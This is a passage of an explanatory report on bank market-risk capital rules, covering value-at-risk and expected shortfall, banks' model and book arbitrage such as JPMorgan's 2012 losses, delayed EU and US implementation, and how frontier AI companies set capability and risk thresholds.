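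Having enough prices doesn't guarantee useful information about tail losses. A bond that trades twice a month through a calm year can pass a test for the number of prices, although none of those prices would show what happens in a crisis.

### The exceptions of March 2020

Exception counts can rise quickly when markets change suddenly, as they did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A bank that held only the S&P 500 share index and used the third-worst day of the previous 250 as its 99% VaR would have had eight exceptions in the 16 trading days from 24 February to 16 March 2020. An accurate model would take about three years to produce that many.

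Real banks held more varied portfolios, but many also had a burst of exceptions. Under the rules at the time, these would have raised capital multipliers at many banks at once, just as they were losing money and markets were short of buyers. Supervisors stepped in to prevent this. On 30 March, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing a separate capital charge for risks missing from their VaR models. In April, the European Central Bank temporarily lowered a part of the multiplier that it sets at its discretion. In June, the European Union changed its law to let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a bank's model.

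The Basel standard also allows for such cases. The Basel Committee says that in "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances", supervisors may let desks keep using their models despite many exceptions or poor attribution results, but the desks must update those models for the new conditions as quickly as practicable. Supervisors may also keep treating a risk factor as modellable when trading largely stops, as long as this doesn't reduce capital requirements.

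There were good reasons for the relief. When nearly every bank has exceptions in the same week, the count does little to distinguish good models from bad ones, and a higher multiplier could force banks to sell into a falling market. But a crisis also provides most of the evidence banks will ever get about extreme losses. If supervisors exclude those days, they judge the models mainly on how well they describe calm markets.

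## Can banks shape the number that limits them?

A bank can lower its capital requirement by taking less risk, but it can also lower the requirement while keeping the same risk. It might choose a model that gives a smaller figure, move an asset under rules that require less capital, or swap risks that the measure counts for risks that it misses. There is good evidence that banks have picked models for their results, and some evidence that they have moved assets to save capital. The case that they swap risks to suit the measure is mostly theoretical, but such swapping is the only one of these problems that a switch from value-at-risk (VaR) to expected shortfall (ES) could solve by itself.

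### Choosing the model

The Basel Committee tested how much modelling choices mattered by giving 15 international banks the same 26 hypothetical portfolios and asking for their risk figures over 20 trading days. The holdings were identical, so any differences had to come from the models or from supervisors' decisions. The committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) found a "substantial difference" between the highest and lowest results for a diversified portfolio. About a quarter of the variation came from the multipliers that supervisors had set for individual banks. Other supervisory decisions also contributed, and a few modelling choices caused most of the variation between the models.

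A second round later that year used more complex portfolios and 17 banks. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the standard deviation of the capital requirement for the two broadest portfolios was between 24% and 30% of the average. For the same assets, a bank one standard deviation above the average would therefore need 1.6 to 1.9 times as much capital as one a standard deviation below. Supervisors' multipliers had become more alike by then, and the vast majority of the variation came from modelling choices.

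The Committee then recalculated each bank's VaR using the same length of data and the same methods for scaling and finding the percentile. This removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the daily gains and losses that the banks had calculated for identical holdings. Banks also differed in how much they reduced their total risk for diversification. For the broadest portfolio, some models cut the sum of the separate risks by 60% and others by as much as 87%. If that sum were 100 at two such banks, one would report 40 and the other 13.

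None of this proves that banks cheated. The Committee did not try to judge which models were right, and it wanted some variety because markets could become less stable if every bank used the same model. But the exercise shows how much a bank could save by choosing among models that supervisors had approved. Expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the tail, does not remove those choices. The Fundamental Review narrowed them by prescribing more of the calculation, including how to select the year of stress.

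JPMorgan changed a VaR model in January 2012 to get a lower figure. By the end of the year, it had lost at least $6.2 billion on the positions the model covered, which became known as the "London Whale" trades because of their size. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the trades, summarised the findings in a letter to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

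The bank's Chief Investment Office invested surplus deposits. It had a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. In December 2011, senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines a bank's minimum capital. Traders estimated that selling enough positions would cost $400 million to $516 million. One of the office's executives proposed cutting about $7 billion from the total by changing models and only $2 billion by changing the positions.

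The following month, the office exceeded its own VaR limit and the limit for the entire bank on four consecutive days. It hurried a new VaR model through the bank's approval process instead of selling anything. The model halved the portfolio's VaR on the day it took effect. Between January and March, the portfolio's face value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion, an increase that would have breached the limits under the old model. In May, the bank found that the new model relied on spreadsheets with manually entered data and faulty formulas. It brought back the old model, and the office's VaR nearly doubled.

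Investigators found that the bank's old VaR model measured the portfolio's risk much more accurately in 2012 than the new one, but staff did have an argument for a lower figure. The analyst who built the new model told investigators that losses should have exceeded the old VaR on at least five days in a hundred, but had not done so once in the previous year. If the old model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of a year with no such losses would have been less than one in 100,000. The old model had probably been too cautious in calm markets, and a supervisor who looked only at how often losses exceeded VaR might well have approved a replacement.

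The office exceeded a limit that JPMorgan had set for itself. The bank used a different VaR, at a different confidence level, to calculate its capital requirement, but the same staff had asked for new capital models that would give lower results. A better measure would not necessarily have prevented the loss. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year of severe stress, almost exactly what it later lost. A senior risk manager dismissed the estimate as "garbage".

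JPMorgan is a single case, and investigators chose it because it went badly. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for a pattern across 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations of individual banks. If a bank's 99% VaR is accurate, exceptions should occur at the same rate regardless of how much risk the bank takes or how much capital it has. If exceptions become more frequent after a bank loses capital, the bank may be under-reporting its risk to save capital.

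The study compared each bank with its own average and allowed for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When the logarithm of a bank's equity-to-assets ratio fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Adding that increase to the average gives 1.71 exceptions in about 63 trading days, or 2.7% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, that rate implies a VaR about 17% too low. A bank with that rate for a full year would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of staying in the green zone, where the capital multiplier does not rise.

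A bank's model might also get worse as its capital falls simply because the bank was badly prepared for a crisis. To separate this from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while one that already has five has incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose from reporting low figures. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

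This supports their explanation but does not prove it. A bank with more exceptions in the past year may just have a worse model, although the difference between four and five exceptions seems too small to explain a fivefold gap. The effect also remained when they controlled for earlier exceptions. A larger limitation is that the sample contains only one global financial crisis. Exceptions averaged 1.52 a quarter from 2007 to 2009 but only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, when an accurate model would have produced 0.63, so banks evidently overstated their risk in calm years. Low capital was most strongly linked to exceptions when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

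Syndicated loans allow a cleaner comparison because several banks lend to the same company. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower estimates of risk. Differences in what the banks owned cannot explain this. The study covers the banking book, but banks have the same incentive in the trading book.

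ES offers little protection against any of this. If a bank fits a curve of fixed shape to its losses and understates their volatility by 17%, its VaR and its ES both fall by 17%.

### Moving the asset

If a bond needs capital of 8 in the banking book and 2 in the trading book, a bank can reduce its capital requirement by 6, without changing its risk, by declaring that it intends to trade the bond. The old boundary between the books depended largely on such intentions, which supervisors found hard to check. The Basel Committee concluded in 2013 that the differences in capital requirements between the books had left the rules open to arbitrage before and during the crisis. UBS, for example, held $50 billion of super senior slices in its trading book, where they needed little capital, but could not sell them when it had to.

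The Committee had considered abandoning intention altogether. One of its 2012 options would have applied trading-book rules wherever a change in an asset's market value could threaten the bank's capital. Most of the comments it received favoured a boundary closer to banks' own practice, so it kept the link to trading and added stricter rules:

- Some assets must go in a particular book, and others, such as listed shares and options, go in the trading book unless the supervisor agrees to an exception.
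- A bank may move an asset later only in exceptional circumstances, with its supervisor's approval and public disclosure. A change in market conditions is not enough.
- If a permitted move lowers the capital requirement, the bank must add the difference back as a separate charge.
- The supervisor may move an asset that it thinks is in the wrong book.

In the example, a bank that moved the bond to the trading book would need capital of 2 for the bond plus another 6, which would run off as the bond matured. The Committee also tried to reduce the reward for choosing one book over the other by bringing the two books' charges for default risk closer together.

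These rules mostly restrict later moves, so a bank still has some choice when it first buys an asset. The Basel Committee also declined to set a numerical test for positions that had stopped trading. JPMorgan's experience suggests that the first choice matters. The bank used different models to set the capital for two groups of its credit derivatives, and in March 2012 an analyst proposed dividing the portfolio between them in whatever way required the least capital. He called the division "a matter of labeling for the capital calculations" and estimated that the bank might be missing a saving of $6.3 billion. Colleagues told him not to put such ideas in writing, then helped him work out the split. The bank required each position to stay in the group where staff had first put it, much as the Committee later proposed for the two books, but staff could still initially choose whichever group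 required less capital.

Banks continued to relabel assets after the reforms, in this case between accounting categories rather than between the trading and banking books. When interest rates rose in 2022 and bonds lost value, American banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities to limit the effect on their reported capital, according to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024). The interest-rate risk remained, and derivatives hedged only 6% of US banking assets against it.

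### Reshaping the risk

Even without manipulating the risk model, a trader can meet a limit by changing which losses the portfolio is exposed to. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows why investors with a VaR limit can end up with larger losses than investors without one.

The reason is that investors will pay more for a dollar that arrives in a crash than for one that arrives in good times, so promising to pay out in a crash earns a high premium. The table gives a simplified example in which a trader faces a 99% VaR limit of 10.

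| Outcome | Probability | Price today of 1 paid in this outcome | Loss without the limit | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 0.90 | none | none |
| Slump | 4% | 0.06 | 20 | 10 |
| Crash | 1% | 0.04 | 30 | 45 |

Without the limit, the trader's VaR is 20. To reduce it to 10, the trader buys protection that pays 10 in a slump. This costs 0.6, which the trader raises by selling protection that pays 15 in a crash. The portfolio now meets the limit, but its loss in a crash has risen by half. The larger crash loss doesn't affect VaR because a crash has only a 1% chance. The 97.5% ES is 24 before and after the trades, so they would not have helped the trader meet an ES limit. Basak and Shapiro proposed a limit based on expected losses as the remedy.

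Their result weakens under more realistic conditions. In their model, the limit applies only to the portfolio's value on one future date. Cuoco and colleagues later found that a VaR limit reduces risk-taking if the investor has to meet it continuously. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou found that the problem also eases if the model includes sudden jumps in prices.

Basak and Shapiro assumed that investors dislike risk. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) considered traders who care little about how large an extreme loss is. A trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, but does not have to repay the money. The bank's shareholders also have limited liability. Armstrong and Brigo proved that an ES limit may not restrain such a trader at all, because the best result the trader can achieve is the same with the limit as without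 it.

Their proof uses trades that earn a modest gain almost always and lose an enormous amount very rarely. Suppose the trader sells protection that pays 1 if some disaster happens. The disaster has probability a, the price of the protection is q, and c is the confidence level. As long as a is less than 1 − c:

ES = a / (1 − c) − q

At the 97.5% level, 1/(1 − c) is 40. If a contract's price is more than 40 times its expected payout, selling it has a negative ES and seems to reduce risk. For example, a contract that pays 2,000 in a disaster with a one-in-100,000 chance might sell for 1, which gives the seller an ES of −0.2. A trader who sells a thousand of them earns 1,000, reports an ES of −200 and could lose about 2 million.

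ES doubles when the position doubles, so a trade with negative ES stays within the limit at any size. This scaling is one of the four rules that make ES a coherent measure. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) extends the argument to other coherent measures, so replacing ES with one of them would not necessarily help.

The original proof needs four assumptions:

- The trader is nearly indifferent to the size of extreme losses.
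- The trader can buy or sell any payoff at the price the market model gives.
- The price of protection, relative to its probability, rises without limit for the worst outcomes.
- The limit applies once, to the portfolio's value at the end of the period.

Regulators should worry about traders with the assumed motives, but such traders aren't necessarily typical. UBS's managers seem to have thought their positions were safe.

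The assumptions about prices are much less realistic. Armstrong and Brigo illustrate their result with the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices. Suppose the average return on shares in that model exceeds the interest rate by half the standard deviation of the return. The price of each dollar of protection against a disaster then reaches 40 times the disaster's probability only when that probability is about one in 30 trillion. The trader would have to risk losing about $750 billion for each dollar gained, and no buyer would believe that the bank could pay.

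A bank could reach the same position much more easily by getting a probability wrong. In the earlier example, a bank sold protection for 1 that pays out 100 if an event with a 0.5% chance occurs, so the 97.5% ES of each contract is 19. If the bank's model puts the chance at 0.02%, ES falls to −0.2, and the bank can sell any number of contracts without breaching the limit. Historical simulation automatically makes this mistake for any event missing from the data, because it gives the event a probability of zero. UBS's super senior slices fit this pattern better than the trades in the proof.

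Banks also check their limits far more often than the proof assumes. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, studied a trader who must satisfy the limit at every moment, with risk measured as if the current position stayed fixed for a short period. The limit then acts as a cap on the size of the position, provided that the asset's return is not too high for its risk. With interest rates near zero, the condition for ES is:

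(average annual return − interest rate) / annual volatility < ES(c) / √Δ

ES(c) is the bell-curve value, 2.34 at the 97.5% level, and Δ is the measurement period in years. For ten trading days, Δ is 0.04 and the right-hand side is about 11.7. The ratio for shares is typically below 1, so the condition holds easily. If shares have a volatility of 20% and return 10 percentage points more than the interest rate, an ES limit of $10 million allows a holding of about $112 million.

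That conclusion applies to a trader who can buy only the assets themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the limit fails again if the trader can use derivatives, because the trader can keep replacing one set of risky options with another while satisfying the limit at every moment. Large banks trade derivatives, so daily checks do not rule out the problem. The argument assumes the trader can find buyers for extreme contracts.

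Armstrong and Brigo suggest limiting a measure that counts each additional dollar of loss more heavily than the last. Such a limit makes it harder for a trader to offset an enormous loss with a long run of small gains, and they show that it can restrain the trader under fairly mild conditions. But this limit, too, would depend on the bank's estimate of how likely the enormous loss was.

### Desk approval, published figures and a floor

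The Committee's main remedies are meant to limit the influence of banks' models. Approving models desk by desk and backing this with the attribution test makes it harder for a bank to hide one desk's poor model in the bank-wide results. These measures would not have been enough at JPMorgan if supervisors had relied on the bank's own controls. The American supervisor found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that its internal reviewers had rejected.

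The Basel Committee also proposed in 2013 that all banks, including those using internal models, publish their standardised requirement for each desk. A disclosure template from the BIS, which hosts the Committee, breaks the standardised requirement down by type of risk, such as shares or interest rates, and banks with internal models must also describe their key modelling choices. A large gap between the standardised and internal-model results gives investors and supervisors a reason to ask questions, but the disclosure only helps if someone does. In 2012, JPMorgan published VaR figures affected by its model changes, and the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs letter says no regulator objected at the time.

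A floor limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by understating risk in its models, even if no one notices the understatement. In 2012 the Basel Committee raised the possibility of using the standardised approach as a minimum for modelled capital. In December 2017 it adopted a floor under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standardised approaches. American regulators proposed in 2026 to leave market risk out of their version.

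The floor can catch only large understatements. If an accurate model and the standardised formula would both give 100, a model that is 17% too low gives 83, which is still above the floor of 72.5. A model that halves the figure gives 50, but the floor might have no effect even then, because it applies to the bank's total. Suppose the standardised approaches give 950 for a bank's loans and other risks and 50 for trading, so the floor is 725. If the bank's models give 740 and 25, the total is 765, which is above the floor even though the trading figure has been halved.

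The usual objection to a floor is that it reduces the reward for better models, and BNP Paribas made a similar complaint in 2012. If a bank's models give a total of 650 and the floor is 725, the bank needs the same capital even if an improved model correctly lowers the total to 600. It also needs no more capital if it takes on extra risk that raises the modelled total to 700 but does not affect the formula used to set the floor. While the modelled total is below the floor, the formula alone sets the requirement, so the bank has a reason to look for risks that the formula underestimates.

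The objection is sound, but there is also a good reason for a floor. A bank can lower its requirement with a more accurate model or a manipulated one, and backtesting evidence suggests that supervisors would often need years to tell the two apart.

A floor also has to use figures that banks cannot choose. In its second test-portfolio exercise, the Basel Committee found that the standardised charge meant to serve as a floor produced the most variable results for one class of complex credit trades. The participating banks had all calculated the charge's inputs with their own internal models.

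## Has the rule lasted?

These safeguards have no effect until countries write them into law, and the largest trading centres have been slow to do that. By early December 2026, more than fourteen years after the Basel Committee proposed expected shortfall (ES), Canada and Japan had applied the new framework. The European Union and the United Kingdom planned to start in 2027, and the United States had not adopted a final rule. The European Commission had also adopted an act that would let banks avoid any increase in capital until the end of 2029.

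### Fourteen years of start dates

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2012 | The Basel Committee proposes ES |
| January 2016 | The Committee adopts the framework, to start in 2019 |
| December 2017 | The Committee's oversight body asks for a review, and the start moves to 2022 |
| January 2019 | The Committee adopts the revised version |
| 2020 | The start moves to 2023 because of the pandemic |
| July 2023 | US regulators publish a first proposal |
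| July 2024 | The EU postpones its own start from 2025 to 2026 |
| June 2025 | The EU postpones again, to 2027 |
| March 2026 | US regulators publish a new proposal |
| June 2026 | The European Commission adopts three years of relief |

Doubts about the rules, and then Covid-19, caused the early delays. Later, countries delayed because they were waiting for each other. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) shows how this happened in Europe.

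The EU's first law on the subject, in 2019, only made banks report what the new rules would require, partly so that lawmakers could take account of later changes abroad. A second law made the requirements binding from January 2025, but let the Commission postpone the start by up to two years and soften the rules for up to three if other countries departed significantly from the Basel standard. In July 2024, the Commission postponed the start by a year because the United States had not said clearly when or how it would act. In June 2025, it added a second year for much the same reason.

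Britain plans to apply the standardised approach (the regulator's fixed formula) from 2027 and internal models from 2028, according to the European Commission. ES sets capital directly only in the internal models, so British banks' own ES figures would not determine their capital until 2028.

### The European act of June 2026

After the framework had been postponed twice, the Commission had no power to delay it again. Its act of 4 June 2026 therefore lets the framework start on 1 January 2027 but weakens it until 31 December 2029.

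The most important part is a multiplier that each bank calculates for itself:

multiplier = requirement under Basel 2.5 / requirement under the new rules

Basel 2.5 is the 2009 package that added a stressed value-at-risk (VaR) to the ordinary one. A bank may use the multiplier if the new rules, after the act's other relief, would require more capital than Basel 2.5 did. The multiplier is the ratio of the old requirement to the new one, so applying it brings the bank's requirement back to the Basel 2.5 level. Banks whose requirements fall under the new rules keep the reduction.

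The table applies this to the four example banks from the earlier calibration discussion. Each holds shares and one other kind of asset, and each needed 105 in capital under Basel 2.5. The figures leave out default risk and the rest of the act.

| Holding alongside the shares | New rules | New rules with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Major currencies | 61 | 61 |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds | 90 | 90 |
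| High-yield corporate bonds | 103 | 103 |
| The least liquid credit risks | 133 | 105 |

The four banks together needed 420 in capital under Basel 2.5, and would need 387 under the new rules, or 359 with the multiplier. The Basel Committee wanted capital to move from liquid holdings to illiquid ones. Under the European act, the liquid banks get their reductions and the illiquid bank avoids its increase, so total capital falls.

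The multiplier also removes most of the effect of ES at the banks that use it. Suppose the fourth bank sells protection against a crash so unlikely that neither of its VaR figures changes, and its requirement under the new rules, before the multiplier, rises from 133 to 160. Its multiplier is 105/133, or 0.79, so at first it needs 126. Banks recalculate the multiplier every three months, and at the next recalculation it falls to 105/160, or 0.66, so the bank needs 105 again. After at most three months, the bank needs no extra capital for the risk of a large, rare loss. The Committee had replaced VaR largely to end the incentive to take such risks.

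A bank that uses the multiplier must keep running and publishing the Basel 2.5 calculation alongside the new one, and if it stops using the multiplier, it cannot start again.

The act also relaxes both tests that check the parts of an ES model. Until the end of 2029, a desk that fails the profit-and-loss attribution test may keep using its model, because banks must treat the two sets of figures the test compares as close even when the test shows they are not. Supervisors will only monitor the results.

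Under the act, a risk factor will count as modellable if the bank finds two real prices for it in a year, whereas the Basel standard requires at least 24. The bank must assume a selling period of 250 days divided by the number of prices, rounded up to the next period in the rules. Five prices give 50 days, which rounds up to 60. Two prices give 125 days, but the longest period in the rules is 120, so 120 presumably applies. A 120-day period multiplies the ten-day loss by about 3.5. The longer period makes the loss estimate more cautious, but the bank still has to fill in a year of daily movements from very few observations.

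Some of the smaller changes also affect rare losses. In their default-risk models, banks must set the default probability to zero for any government whose bonds need no default capital under the standardised approach. The Commission's reason is that a bank with a model would otherwise need more capital for those bonds than a bank without one. The act also cuts the main component of the standardised approach by 10% and lets banks calculate ES weekly instead of daily.

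The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could block the act. They have three months to object, which can be extended by another three, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. If neither objects, the act applies from 1 January 2027.

### The American proposals

US regulators published their first proposal for the rule in July 2023. *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, describes it as stricter than the Basel standard in ways that would have significantly raised capital requirements across the banking system. Banks and others objected strongly, and some of the regulators' officials dissented. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew the proposal and published a replacement.

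The replacement proposal keeps expected shortfall. The Federal Reserve's fact sheet, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), repeats the Basel Committee's main argument, that expected shortfall "better accounts for tail risk" than value-at-risk. The proposal also adopts longer selling periods for less liquid risks and a standardised approach as a "credible fallback" for banks without approved models.

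The market risk rules would cover the nine holding companies in the top two categories that US regulators use for large banks. They would also cover any other bank with more than $5 billion of trading activity, up from $1 billion now, or with trading equal to at least 10% of its assets.

The agencies estimate that the proposal would raise market risk-weighted assets at the nine holding companies by 21%, from $453 billion to $546 billion. This is close to the 22% average increase that the Basel Committee expected from its 2019 rules. But the agencies also proposed lower surcharges for the largest banks and are changing the annual stress tests, which set part of each bank's requirement. They estimated the combined effect of these changes on required common equity tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. In the table that Debevoise reproduces, the amount required for market risk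 falls from $49 billion to $42 billion. That is a cut of 14%, although the table gives 5.8%. By either figure, the package would reduce the capital required for market risk while adopting a measure meant to capture more of that risk.

Trading also exposes banks to the failure of their trading partners, to fraud and to errors. With these risks included, the agencies estimate that the capital required for trading activities would rise from $224 billion to $242 billion. Much of the increase comes from a new charge for losses on derivatives when the other party becomes less creditworthy. The American package therefore does not simply favour trading, but the increase comes from outside the part of the rules that uses ES.

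Large banks asked for further changes when the comment period closed (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 18 June 2026). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026). The vote is scheduled for 10 December, according to an investment newsletter that cites the Board's meeting notice (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

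A vote would settle the rule's text, but the rule might not take effect soon. The March proposal had no start date, and the agencies asked the public to suggest one.

### How much capital expected shortfall governs

US regulators required internal VaR models from 1998, but the new framework lets each bank choose whether to apply to use one. The European Commission refers to "very limited adoption worldwide" of internal models for market risk but doesn't give a count.

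According to the Commission, low use of models reinforces itself. A bank can reduce its non-modellable risk factors by buying price data from an outside vendor that pools many banks' trades, but vendors have little reason to build such services while few banks use models. Without the data, more risk factors count as non-modellable, the capital charge for them rises, and models become less attractive. Banks considering a model also had to consider the cost of daily calculations and the risk that a desk would fail the attribution test and lose its approval.

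If most banks use the fixed formula, the dispute over ES and VaR concerns a small amount of capital. At the nine American holding companies, market risk would make up about 7% of risk-weighted assets under the March proposal, and the part calculated with ES models would be smaller. Where the formula applies, ES would affect capital only indirectly, through its influence on the risk weights.

The Committee might not regret banks' retreat from models, because a bank under a fixed formula cannot lower its capital requirement by choosing a more flattering model, as JPMorgan's staff did in 2012. The formula would also have worked better than UBS's model for its mortgage securities. But a formula covers only the risks its designers thought of, and expected shortfall ties capital to a bank's own tail losses only where the bank uses a model.

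### Competition and correction

Countries may have weakened a sound rule because none wanted its banks to need more capital than their foreign rivals, or they may have fixed a rule whose tests rejected good models.

Competition is a constraint because a company that wants to hedge its currency risk can ask banks in Paris, London and New York for a price on the same contract. Suppose the Paris bank needs capital of 133 and the New York bank 105 for the same set of trades, and shareholders' money costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money. The Paris bank then has an extra cost of 1.4 a year, which it must charge to customers or take out of its profit. The European Commission notes that countries adopted the standard on the premise that all would apply it in the same way and at the same time. That premise no longer held once the United States fell behind.

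The American agencies also followed the international standard less closely than the EU had hoped. They started from existing US rules and adopted Basel's treatments only where they judged that these improved the rules and suited American banks. The Commission then cited departures in the American proposal as a reason for its own. Its act covers points on which other countries had already departed from the standard, and also points on which they were "extremely likely" to do so.

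Still, some of the tests were probably too harsh. The European Commission reports that several desks had trouble passing the attribution test, and that the failures "may not necessarily be linked to model deficiencies". Hedging could cause such a failure. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of 10, and its risk model misses them by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the rank correlation between the actual and modelled results is about 0.99. The desk then hedges nine-tenths of its risk, which reduces the standard deviation of its results to 1. The error stays the same, so the correlation falls to about 0.69. This is below the limit of 0.70, so the desk can no longer use its model, even though the model is as accurate as before.

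That example supports the banks' case less than it seems to. The model's error is as large as the desk's remaining risk after hedging, and mismatches between bonds and their hedges cost many banks money in 2008. A test that fails such desks may be detecting an important problem, and the bank has little reason to investigate if the result is monitored but carries no penalty.

The case for correcting the treatment of non-modellable risk factors is stronger. The Basel Committee concluded in 2019 that the charge was too high and relaxed it, but the Commission still found the relaxed charge larger than expected. The longer selling periods in the European act suggest an attempt to replace the charge with something more workable.

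The American case also rests partly on correcting earlier rules. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records the argument that the post-crisis reforms were necessary, but that excessive requirements for low-risk activities had restricted credit and pushed business towards less regulated firms. This argument is about calibration, but it is also about competition from firms outside the banking system rather than from abroad.

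The European multiplier is much harder to explain as a correction. It applies after the act has relaxed the tests, and it cancels any remaining increase, including any that comes from a bank's tail risk or from assets it could not sell in a crisis. If the Commission had only wanted to fix faulty tests, it could have stopped after relaxing them. For banks facing an increase, the multiplier has nearly the same effect as a third postponement, which the Commission no longer had the power to grant.

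The Commission's wording is weaker evidence than its choice of tools. The act refers to the "level playing field" throughout, but the escape clause allows changes only in response to what other countries do, so the Commission would have had to give that reason even for a change it wanted on technical grounds.

Faulty tests probably explain much of the relief on internal models, while competition probably explains the European delays and the multiplier. The multiplier matters more for the amount of capital because it can cancel an increase of any size. None of the three jurisdictions has proposed a permanent return to VaR. Their disputes have been over how much capital the new framework should require and whose banks should have to meet it first.

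The European relief ends on 31 December 2029 unless lawmakers extend it. The Commission has said it will consider the next steps in a report on the competitiveness of EU banks. If it then replaces the tests with better ones and lets the multiplier expire, the relief will look more like a correction. Extending the multiplier after other countries have put their rules into force would be hard to defend, even on grounds of competition.

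## How limits on catastrophic AI risk are set now, and what people propose to borrow from banking

A bank's limit is an amount of money, calculated from an estimate of what the bank might lose. For frontier AI, a company usually describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, then promises to have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model with that ability, or sometimes before it finishes building one. In late 2026, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

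### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave the first full account of the alternatives. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that adds more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack killing 1,000 people. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs extra safeguards.

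Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on how much calculation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds only to decide which models need a closer look, because computing power is a very rough guide to danger.

Capabilities are a better guide, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first and use it to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

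To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a company needs a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. The company sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

Suppose a company will accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The company estimates that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack.

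| Model's ability | Chance that a group succeeds because of the model | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk if safeguards stop 95% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in a million |
| Medium | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |

The capability threshold belongs at the medium level, where the risk without safeguards first exceeds one in 10,000. Safeguards that stop 95% of groups are enough at that level, but at the high level they would have to stop 99.5%.

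The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. If two groups a year would try instead of 20, the risk at the medium level would fall to one in 50,000, and the company would need no safeguards until the high level. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it.

They found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. Google DeepMind still defines its main thresholds as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. In the example, that approach would put the threshold at or below the low level. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, but it also means the company doesn't have to guess how many groups would try.

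### What the rules of late 2026 limit

The EU has a Code of Practice for companies that must comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. California has the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with both. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

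The figures determine which risks the company has to manage, but set no limit on how likely such an incident can be. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of most of these risks, and will not release a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels". It does not express those levels as a number, and the tiers it uses to classify models describe capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy, sets a much higher bar for severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer document's bar for financial damage is at least 200 times lower, yet both documents describe the most dangerous biological and cyber capabilities in the same words. OpenAI therefore probably did not derive these capability thresholds from a level of harm by a calculation like the one above.

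Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no general figure for the severity or probability of a catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example. For each capability threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophic harm.

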